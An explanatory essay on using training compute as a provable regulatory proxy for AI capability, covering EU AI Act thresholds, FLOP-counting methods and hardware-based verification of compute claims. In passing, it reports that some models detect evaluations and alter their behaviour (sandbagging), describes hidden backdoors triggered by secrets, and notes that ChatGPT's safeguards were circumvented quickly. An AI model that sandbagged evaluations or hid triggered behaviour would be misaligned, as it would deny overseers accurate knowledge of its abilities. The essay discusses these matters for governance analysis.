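# Training compute as a provable stand-in for AI capability

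## Why rules count compute when the worry is capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a limit is called a compute threshold. It can serve as a filter, so that models above it face reporting, testing or other scrutiny, or as a ceiling that nobody may exceed without permission.

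The people who write these rules fear that a model could help a criminal break into the control systems of a power grid or help a terrorist make a pathogen. Their rules count compute rather than capabilities because nobody can yet prove what a model is unable to do, but a developer can count the operations used to train it and, under some conditions, prove the count to an outsider.

### How a model is trained

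A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of calculation, called an architecture. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so is the output. To train a language model, a program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word, measures the error (the "loss") and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

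That long first stage is called pre-training. Post-training is whatever the developer does to the model afterwards to make it more useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to the good attempts.

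Most of the operations are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that compute here means a number of operations, not a speed. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week at top speed, and longer in practice because real chips run slower than that.

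Post-training complicates the use of training compute as a measure of capability. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. Yet post-training as a whole could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Those figures date from 2024 and may now be too low. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on this year's international survey of AI risks, capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

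### Why nobody can prove a capability absent

A capability is what someone with a given skill, set of tools and budget can get a model to do. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and can involve better prompts, access to a search engine or a code interpreter, fine-tuning, or more computing time per question. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability as present if the model's average score, over a fixed distribution of questions and a fixed distribution of prompts, stays significantly above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. The definition separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training. This distinction gives regulators limited reassurance, because the people they worry about may be willing to train the model further.

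Under the definition, the result also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. A model with a low average on one distribution of prompts may still do well on another. A single failure is weak evidence of inability, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, because the model may have erred by chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring software may have misread the answer.

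One success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't, because an untried prompt, tool or affordable round of extra training might still produce the ability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers worked on ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. That episode concerned safeguards rather than raw ability, but the lesson also applies to capability tests, because the public was better than the testers at eliciting behaviour from the model.

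A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which evaluators call sandbagging when it is strategic. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same survey, reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. This doesn't prove that any model has hidden a dangerous skill, but it means that a poor score could reflect either a lack of ability or a model holding back. A dishonest developer could also deliberately arrange for a model to score low. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger and are cryptographically hard to find without it.

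Testers cannot try every prompt. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens each. Testers therefore sample, which supports a weaker kind of conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even this is slightly optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and 95% confidence supports only a bound of about three failures per million miles. A larger problem is that the bound holds only under the test conditions, and an attacker changes those by searching for a prompt that works instead of drawing prompts at random.

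### What Rice's theorem does and does not settle

Some authors think a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 poses a deeper barrier. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

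No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain password. If one could, it could also tell whether any program A eventually finishes. We would write a new program that runs A with its output suppressed and then prints the password, and we would check that program. It prints the password if and only if A finishes. But Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

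Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial condition on its outputs. Fox (2024) uses a different formalism in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* and disagrees, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral.

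A regulator does not need to settle that dispute, because the model under review is one network with fixed parameters, not an arbitrary program. It accepts inputs up to some maximum length and calculates with numbers of limited precision. Its possible inputs are therefore finite in number, and a computer could in principle go through them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that is otherwise very pessimistic about verification, concedes that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, though intractable in the worst case.

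In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any input makes a transformer encoder, a simpler relative of the networks behind chatbots, give a particular output. This is the simplest version of asking whether any prompt can bring out a given behaviour. With unlimited input length and idealised arithmetic, the problem is undecidable. Bounding the input length makes it decidable, but still NP-complete or worse, depending on how the bound is written. (No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.) With numbers of fixed width, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which means no efficient algorithm can solve every case, and the researchers call complete automatic checking practically intractable. These are worst-case results about whole classes of networks, so a particular network might be easier to check, and methods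 that sometimes answer "don't know" remain possible.

Even a fast procedure would need a formal description of the output to look for, and nobody has a formula for "helps a novice make a pathogen". Whether a piece of advice helps depends on the novice, the laboratory and the pathogen. The result would also go out of date as soon as someone fine-tuned the network or connected it to new tools.

Training compute is a fact about how a model was made, so the model's behaviour doesn't change it. Two developers could produce identical parameters even if one trained efficiently and the other wasted half its operations. Evidence of how much compute was used therefore has to come from the training run and the chips that performed it.

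### What "proven" can mean

People who work on verifying compute use "proven" for claims of quite different strength. A cryptographic proof that a computation took place is data that the developer produces along with the result. The verifier can check it with a comparatively short calculation, without trusting the developer or the developer's chips, because forging it would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. An attestation is a statement about what the hardware ran, which the hardware signs with a secret key inside the chip. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the circuit.

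Inspecting or re-running a random sample gives good evidence of how much compute a developer used, but poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a developer has falsified one segment in a hundred, an inspector who re-runs 300 segments chosen at random has about a 5% chance of missing every false one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A developer who falsified one segment in a million would nearly always go undetected, but so small a lie would barely change the compute total. When the sample is a set of prompts used to test for a capability, the one prompt it misses may be the dangerous one.

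Cryptography can also prove that a particular model gave particular answers to a fixed list of questions. This does not prove that the model lacks a capability, because the proof covers only those questions and the version of the model that was tested.

### Chips that run only code with a proof

What one can prove about an AI workload matters because some researchers want AI safety to rest entirely on proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the boldest version of this idea. They propose that powerful chips should run only "proof-carrying code", which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. The chip would check the proof first and refuse to run the program if the check failed.

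This avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, because the chip never has to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. It only has to reject any program without a valid proof, including many harmless ones. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Tegmark and Omohundro would leave that to AI. Checking one is easy, and they point to a proof checker for mathematics that is 300 lines of code. Humans would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

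Their examples of what such a chip could enforce include an expiry date for the code and a limit on where the hardware can operate. The hardware could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could slow or shut down an AI system by cutting off the supply. These measures all limit when, where or how much a machine computes. Tegmark and Omohundro do not explicitly describe a cap on training compute, but a token good for a fixed number of operations would come close to one.

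They are far more guarded about capability. They say that tests can prove that problems exist but never that there are none, and they expect that powerful proof-carrying programs "will generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy inside to verify formally. They hope AI will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code whose properties can be proved. The proposal to prove safety properties is therefore largely a proposal to stop deploying the kind of model that current compute rules cover.

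They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. The logic is fair enough for a machine with finitely many states, but it guarantees only that a true property has a proof of some length. The complexity results above suggest that for a large network the proof could be hopelessly long, so a property might hold without anyone ever being able to prove it.

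Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a broader family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". Its three components are a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, is at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start only at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

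The people most optimistic about proof treat limits on computation as relatively easy to specify. One of their worked examples is the management of a data centre. Its specification includes "legal compliance with e.g. compute caps", and its world model includes cryptographically secured hardware. Elsewhere they list hardware with a provable geofence, time limit or kill switch among the tasks that need no complex specification, whereas a guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is hard to specify because "harm" is vague.

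Doubts about the programme predate it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was not convinced that provably safe artificial general intelligence is feasible and added that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when our understanding of physics next changes. His objection applies to proofs about what an AI will do in the world, but it has much less force against a proof that a chip performed a certain number of multiplications.

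### From the count to the risk

Under a compute rule, the developer proves how much compute it used to train a model. From that count, the regulator infers roughly how capable the model is, and from the capability, how much risk it brings. A better proof makes the count more certain, but even a perfect cryptographic proof would not make either inference more reliable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts possible rules by where they apply on this chain. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold requires safety measures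 once a model can do a specified thing, such as give usable instructions for a biological weapon. A compute threshold is even further removed from harm, and Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk.

They would still use risk, capability and compute, each for a different purpose. Risk is what matters in principle, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide much. Capability is easier to evaluate, and they want it to be the main trigger for safety measures, though it leaves out how many malicious actors there are, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Compute should serve as an initial filter and should never decide by itself whether a risky activity may go ahead. On that view, a treaty that used compute as a ceiling would rely too heavily on the link from compute to capability to risk, unless its drafters had another reason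 for the ceiling, such as that states that distrust each other can't verify anything else.

The case for starting with compute is mostly that it can be measured early and easily. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. It is easy to calculate, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Because it tracks the cost of training, a high threshold exempts small firms. They also argue that compute tracks risk well enough to be useful, since models trained with more compute have had lower loss, and models with lower loss have tended to be more capable. How close that relationship is remains an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one capability to another.

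The chain can fail in two ways. The first is drift, in which the relation between compute and capability changes even though nobody is evading the rule. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute that a given capability requires. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is then as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^25 used to be, so the threshold has become laxer even though its number hasn't changed. Heim and Koessler insist that this gradual improvement is not circumvention, and they are right that the remedy differs, because a regulator can measure drift and adjust the threshold.

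The other is gaming, in which developers stay under the threshold while keeping the capability. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues apply the law to AI systems that optimise a stand-in for harm, but it applies equally to companies. A developer might train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or move computation from training to use. Changing the threshold does little to prevent this. The regulator has to change what counts towards it, and each change gives developers a new definition to work around.

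Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to game, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. That holds as long as the training method stays the same, but the developer with the most to gain is the one who finds a different method. Other metrics can be gamed too. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds would tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, and a company could test for a capability without trying hard to find it.

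Drift and gaming can look alike in practice because intent is hard to establish from outside. A firm that trains a small model on a large one's outputs may only want to save money, but its model still falls below the threshold. One sign of gaming would be a cluster of models just below the threshold, since better algorithms alone give firms no reason to stop there.

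## Choosing what to measure and counting it

Training compute is one of several quantities that a rule could limit. A good one would rise with capability, be known to the developer before release, be checkable by an outsider, and be hard for the developer to reduce without losing capability. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

| Quantity | Known before release? | Can an outsider check it? | Hard to game? | Tracks capability? |
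|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Yes, and roughly before training | Yes, from chips and running time | Yes, for a given training method | Moderately |
| Parameters | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weakly to moderately |
| Training data | Yes | The amount, but hardly the quality | Fairly | Moderately |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes, from cloud providers' records | Partly, because newer chips do more per hour | Moderately, after conversion to FLOP |
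| Cluster size | Yes | Yes | Partly, because a small cluster can run for longer | Weakly |
| Money spent | Yes | Partly | Partly, because it depends on accounting choices | Moderately, but prices change |
| Number of users | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Hardly |
| Effective compute | Yes, but only after training | Partly | Partly | Moderately to well |

Five of these rows draw on a first-pass ranking of 11 metrics by Heim and Koessler, who looked at correlation with risk rather than with capability alone. They did not rank chip-hours, cluster size or money.

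Parameters are easy to count, but their number doesn't reflect how long training lasted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give figures for two models, one with 3.8 billion parameters and one with 600 million. The smaller model took about 1.7 times as much compute because it trained on far more text. The amount of data doesn't reflect the size of the model, and there is no standard unit for data quality. Training FLOP combines parameters and data in one number, which is one of the Commission's reasons for using it.

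Adjusting chip-hours for the type of chip and the share of its capacity used gives an estimate of FLOP. The type matters because an Nvidia H100 can perform about three times as many operations per hour as the older A100. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate each customer's total FLOP in this way, since the total is an upper bound on any single job. A low total therefore rules out a large training run on that company's chips, but a customer with a high total might have trained many small models or only run models for users.

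Cluster size only measures what an owner could train. A 2023 US executive order, now defunct, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. But a cluster a tenth as large, working at 40% of full speed, would do the same in under ten months.

Cost is a more intuitive measure. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7 million, assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an H100. At the same price but with chips running at 40% of full speed, it would cost nearly $13 million, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) find it unclear whether a cost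 limit should include salaries and experiments. They also estimate that the number of operations a given sum buys grows about 1.35 times each year, or roughly 4.5 times over five years. They consider a cost threshold feasible but see little advantage in it.

The number of users indicates how widely mistakes and misuse could spread. It doesn't reflect the risk from a model stolen before release, and developers rarely know it in advance. The AI Act uses it as a supplementary criterion and presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

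Heim and Koessler concede that training FLOP tracks risk less well than capability tests, effective compute (which adjusts for better algorithms) or risk estimates do. But capability tests and effective compute require a trained model, and good risk estimates take a great deal of work. Developers can estimate FLOP before training, so they can tighten security before there are valuable parameters to steal. A FLOP count also means the same thing over time, whereas benchmarks soon go out of date. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold suits specialised biology tools, which usually need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data.

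### Counting from the model

When a language model processes a token, each parameter normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter for the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

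training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so in one of the Commission's examples, 164 passes through 61 billion tokens count as about 10 trillion tokens.

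The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens in a text to one another. That work grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. The simple figure is only about 6% lower than the detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues compare it with. The formula would underestimate by more if a developer trained mainly on very long texts.

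The Commission's test for when the shortcut is safe seems too weak to catch this. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length, the amount of text a model handles at once. A model with a billion parameters would pass with any context much shorter than 12 billion tokens. The 2020 paper that the Commission cites for the formula compares the context with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.

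Mixture-of-experts models need a different adjustment, because only the parameters active for each token belong in the formula. In these models, a small routing network sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using all 600 billion by mistake would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it. The Commission offers the shortcut formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. Its general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, works for both kinds.

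### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The earlier figure of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP for an A100 running for a week was calculated at full rated speed, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips to finish. Utilisation is the speed a chip achieves as a share of its peak, so a chip can be busy all the time and still have low utilisation. In language-model training, utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40%, the A100 would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

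Analysts can check one method against the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is plausible, since training a leading model usually takes two to four months. A claim that the training took three weeks would imply that the chips ran faster than their top speed.

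Numerical precision complicates the hardware count. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The auditor has to use the rated speed for the format the developer used, or the result could be wrong by a factor of two. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends counting every operation equally whatever its precision. The European Commission does the same. This makes sense for a measure of capability because, as Erben and colleagues note, a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one with the same number of operations.

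Counting every operation equally is harder for some experimental networks, which use one-bit parameters and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for these networks, but they derived that figure from the energy the operations use, which is inconsistent with equal counting. The AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, while the Frontier Model Forum counts whole-number operations too. That difference would matter if developers moved much of their training to whole-number arithmetic.

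The hardware method captures all the work on a developer's own chips, but it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses work on other companies' chips. The model method can assign operations to particular stages of training, but it requires details of the design and data that companies prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean, so that estimates of 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 would become about 1.2 × 10^25.

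The Commission is less demanding and lets a developer use any method that the developer believes is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true count was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This seems tolerable for a filter. Heim and Koessler point out that the compute in leading pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 30% error amounts to little more than two months of growth. A treaty that used the same threshold as a ceiling would have to specify which side bears the uncertainty.

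### What belongs in the count

Neither method specifies which operations count as training. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced.

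Under the Commission's broad rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. If a developer starts from existing parameters or merges several models, the compute used to produce those parameters counts as well. Otherwise a developer could split one long training run into two and report only the second.

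The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts too, including data the developer rejects. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generation can easily take more compute than the training itself. Suppose the answers are of equal length and the model is training on its own output. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on one takes about six, so generating 100 answers takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 takes 60.

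Reinforcement learning raises the same issue, because the model's many attempts take compute too. The Commission does not mention these attempts specifically, but they would probably count under its general rule. Erben and colleagues would clearly count them, and give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count that left out the games would have missed over 99% of the computation.

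The Commission does not count safety testing, research that only teaches the developer's staff something, or calculations that a developer repeats to save memory. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Some exclusions look easy to exploit. Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a company might lower its total by publishing its dataset. Because failed experiments in making synthetic data are also excluded, a company could be tempted to describe a batch of rejected answers, which does count, as a failed experiment.

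Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training compute alone. The research linking compute to performance describes pre-training compute, they wrote, so adding the other stages lacks an empirical basis. Fine-tuning used so little compute that including it would hardly change the total. Developers also fine-tune a model many times, often at companies that had no part in the original training, so a new count for every version would be a heavy burden. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to allow for the gains from post-training when choosing the threshold, perhaps with a safety margin of a factor of ten.

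### How large post-training has become

The claim that post-training uses little compute has become less accurate. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. Developers have since expanded reasoning training, a form of post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems at length. Compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If a developer spent a tenth as much compute on reasoning training as on pre-training, and both grew at those rates, they would be equal within about four to seven months. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast once it takes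 up most of the budget, but by then a count of pre-training alone would miss most of the compute.

The best-documented case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. Over 8,000 steps of that training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. For OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI guesses that reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its probable base model. With that training and more computation per question, the score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%.

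Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared details of how it divided its compute. Given Epoch AI's growth rates, it is unsafe to assume that other developers have stayed near R1-Zero's one-fifth.

Heim himself co-authored the 2025 study, which recommends counting, by default, all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. He and his co-authors did not necessarily agree with every claim in it. According to the study, they would probably not have expected a year earlier that so much compute would move to post-training. The study also proposes that developers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. It estimates that post-training accounted for about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, so the exemption could leave out the kind of run that changed their view,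 unless the regulator asked for it.

The argument about burden still holds for companies that adapt somebody else's model, and the Commission has a separate rule for them. The argument is much weaker for the original developer, which plans and pays for its own reinforcement learning. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, it would fall below the EU threshold on the 2024 proposal and above it on the Commission's count. A rule that left out reinforcement learning would give companies a reason to move more of their training into it.

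Heim and Koessler's empirical objection to adding the stages together remains strong. One operation of reasoning training can improve a model far more than one operation of further pre-training, as Epoch AI argues, so two models with the same total may differ widely in capability. Including post-training stops developers from avoiding the threshold by shifting compute to that stage, but it doesn't make the total a better measure of capability. Regulators could ask for a separate figure for each stage, which developers using the model method can readily produce, and still apply the threshold to the total.

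### How much of the counting is settled

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the American and European laws set thresholds for the number of operations without specifying how to treat low-precision arithmetic or newer model designs. She also argued that neither threshold had a clear scientific justification. Heim and Koessler thought her paper lacked nuance, but they too acknowledged that no standard method of measurement existed.

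The European Commission has since settled much of this for developers in Europe. It accepts two methods, allows a margin of error, treats different precisions equally, and lists what to leave out. The Frontier Model Forum agrees on precision and repeated calculations, and also excludes discarded branches of a model. It allows simplifications that change the total by less than 5%. It counts models trained at least partly together as one, but a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter as two.

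Researchers still disagree about whether to count work that shapes a model without directly updating its parameters. Epoch AI objects to leaving out reward models, since they take substantial compute and strongly affect what a model learns. Synthetic data can also take substantial compute. In an extreme case, generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. Erben and colleagues would have left out most synthetic data because other developers can reuse it and the compute behind it is hard to trace, though they acknowledged that recital 111 includes it.

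The Commission's guidelines explain how it will enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret "cumulative" compute.

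## Proving the count to a verifier who does not trust the developer

Developers report their own training compute, so a verifier still has to decide whether to believe the count. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom include no independent technical check on these reports.

Researchers use "prover" for the party that makes the claim and "verifier" for the party that needs convincing. The prover may be a company that answers to a regulator. Under a treaty, it may be a government, with its own hackers and chip engineers and the power to make companies help it cheat.

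### Declared runs and hidden runs

A verifier has to establish that each declared run used the compute the developer stated, and that the developer carried out no large undeclared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the search for hidden runs into looking for secret work in known data centres and looking for undeclared data centres. A developer who cheats will look for the weakest check, so excellent evidence about declared runs is worth little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

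Enforcing a compute threshold requires searching for hidden runs, because a company that truthfully declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP may also have trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in another building. This search is much harder than checking a declaration. A developer can support a claim about one run by handing over code, data and saved copies of the model, but the claim that there was no other run covers every chip the developer controls, at every hour.

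This leaves little room for error. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 1% of that, so a verifier who can account for 98% of the owner's computing could still miss two such runs.

Hidden work also affects the count for declared runs. Evidence that a computation took place shows the minimum compute a developer used, but checking that the developer stayed below a threshold requires a maximum. If the developer trained on private synthetic data from an undeclared run, the European Commission's rules would count the compute used to produce that data, so even a flawless record of the final run would give too low a total.

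### How Shavit's design works

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a design that later work on verification still draws on. The design aims to cover both declared and hidden training runs. The title refers to Chinchilla, a large language model from 2022.

A large model's parameters, or weights, do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips. In the first step, a chip's built-in software, or firmware, would briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The firmware would store the hash where only it can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.

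The verifier cannot tell the size of a training run from a hash alone, so the developer would have to keep a transcript of the training, with the code and settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved along the way. For each hash found on an inspected chip, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The verifier repeats parts of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, and can then work out the total compute from it.

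Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its firmware, so the design relies on physical inspection rather than logs sent over a network. Inspectors would choose chips at random and either visit them or have the owner ship them to a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering, since most attacks on a chip leave physical damage.

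None of this works if the owner has chips that the inspectors don't know about. An international body would therefore track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory. Tracking is easier because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make the necessary chips in 2023.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to see every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit's formula gives the number to inspect in each monitoring period:

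s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × M))

- s is the number of chips to inspect per monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot.
- H is the threshold in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
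- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.
- M is the length of the monitoring period in days.

H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the work in time, and dividing it by C gives the fraction of the owner's chips this represents. The term with e is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period. The ratio of logarithms is the number of random picks needed to reduce the chance of missing every incriminating chip to 1 − p. The factor M ÷ T accounts for runs that last through several rounds of inspection.

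An owner with 100,000 H100s would need at least 3,819 of them, or 3.8%, to reach a threshold of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, since each chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day at full speed. At 0.1 snapshots a day, each chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in that time, so q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run, is about 3.6%. For 90% detection, the number of chips to inspect, s, is ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9637), or about 62 a month and roughly 760 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, which matches a simpler approximation that is slightly high.

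The 90% guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. Snapshots from the first H operations can't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and the formula covers only snapshots from a further H operations. To get the same guarantee for runs half that size, the verifier has to halve H, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

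More generally, the burden grows in proportion to the number of chips and shrinks as the threshold rises. Shavit gives these figures for the same 30 days, snapshot rate and detection probability:

| Threshold in FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
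| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

For a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of a quarter of the smaller owner's chips every year. This matters for any regulator that plans to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve.

A cheating developer gains little by stretching the run over more time. Fewer chips are used, but they go through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that the probability of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

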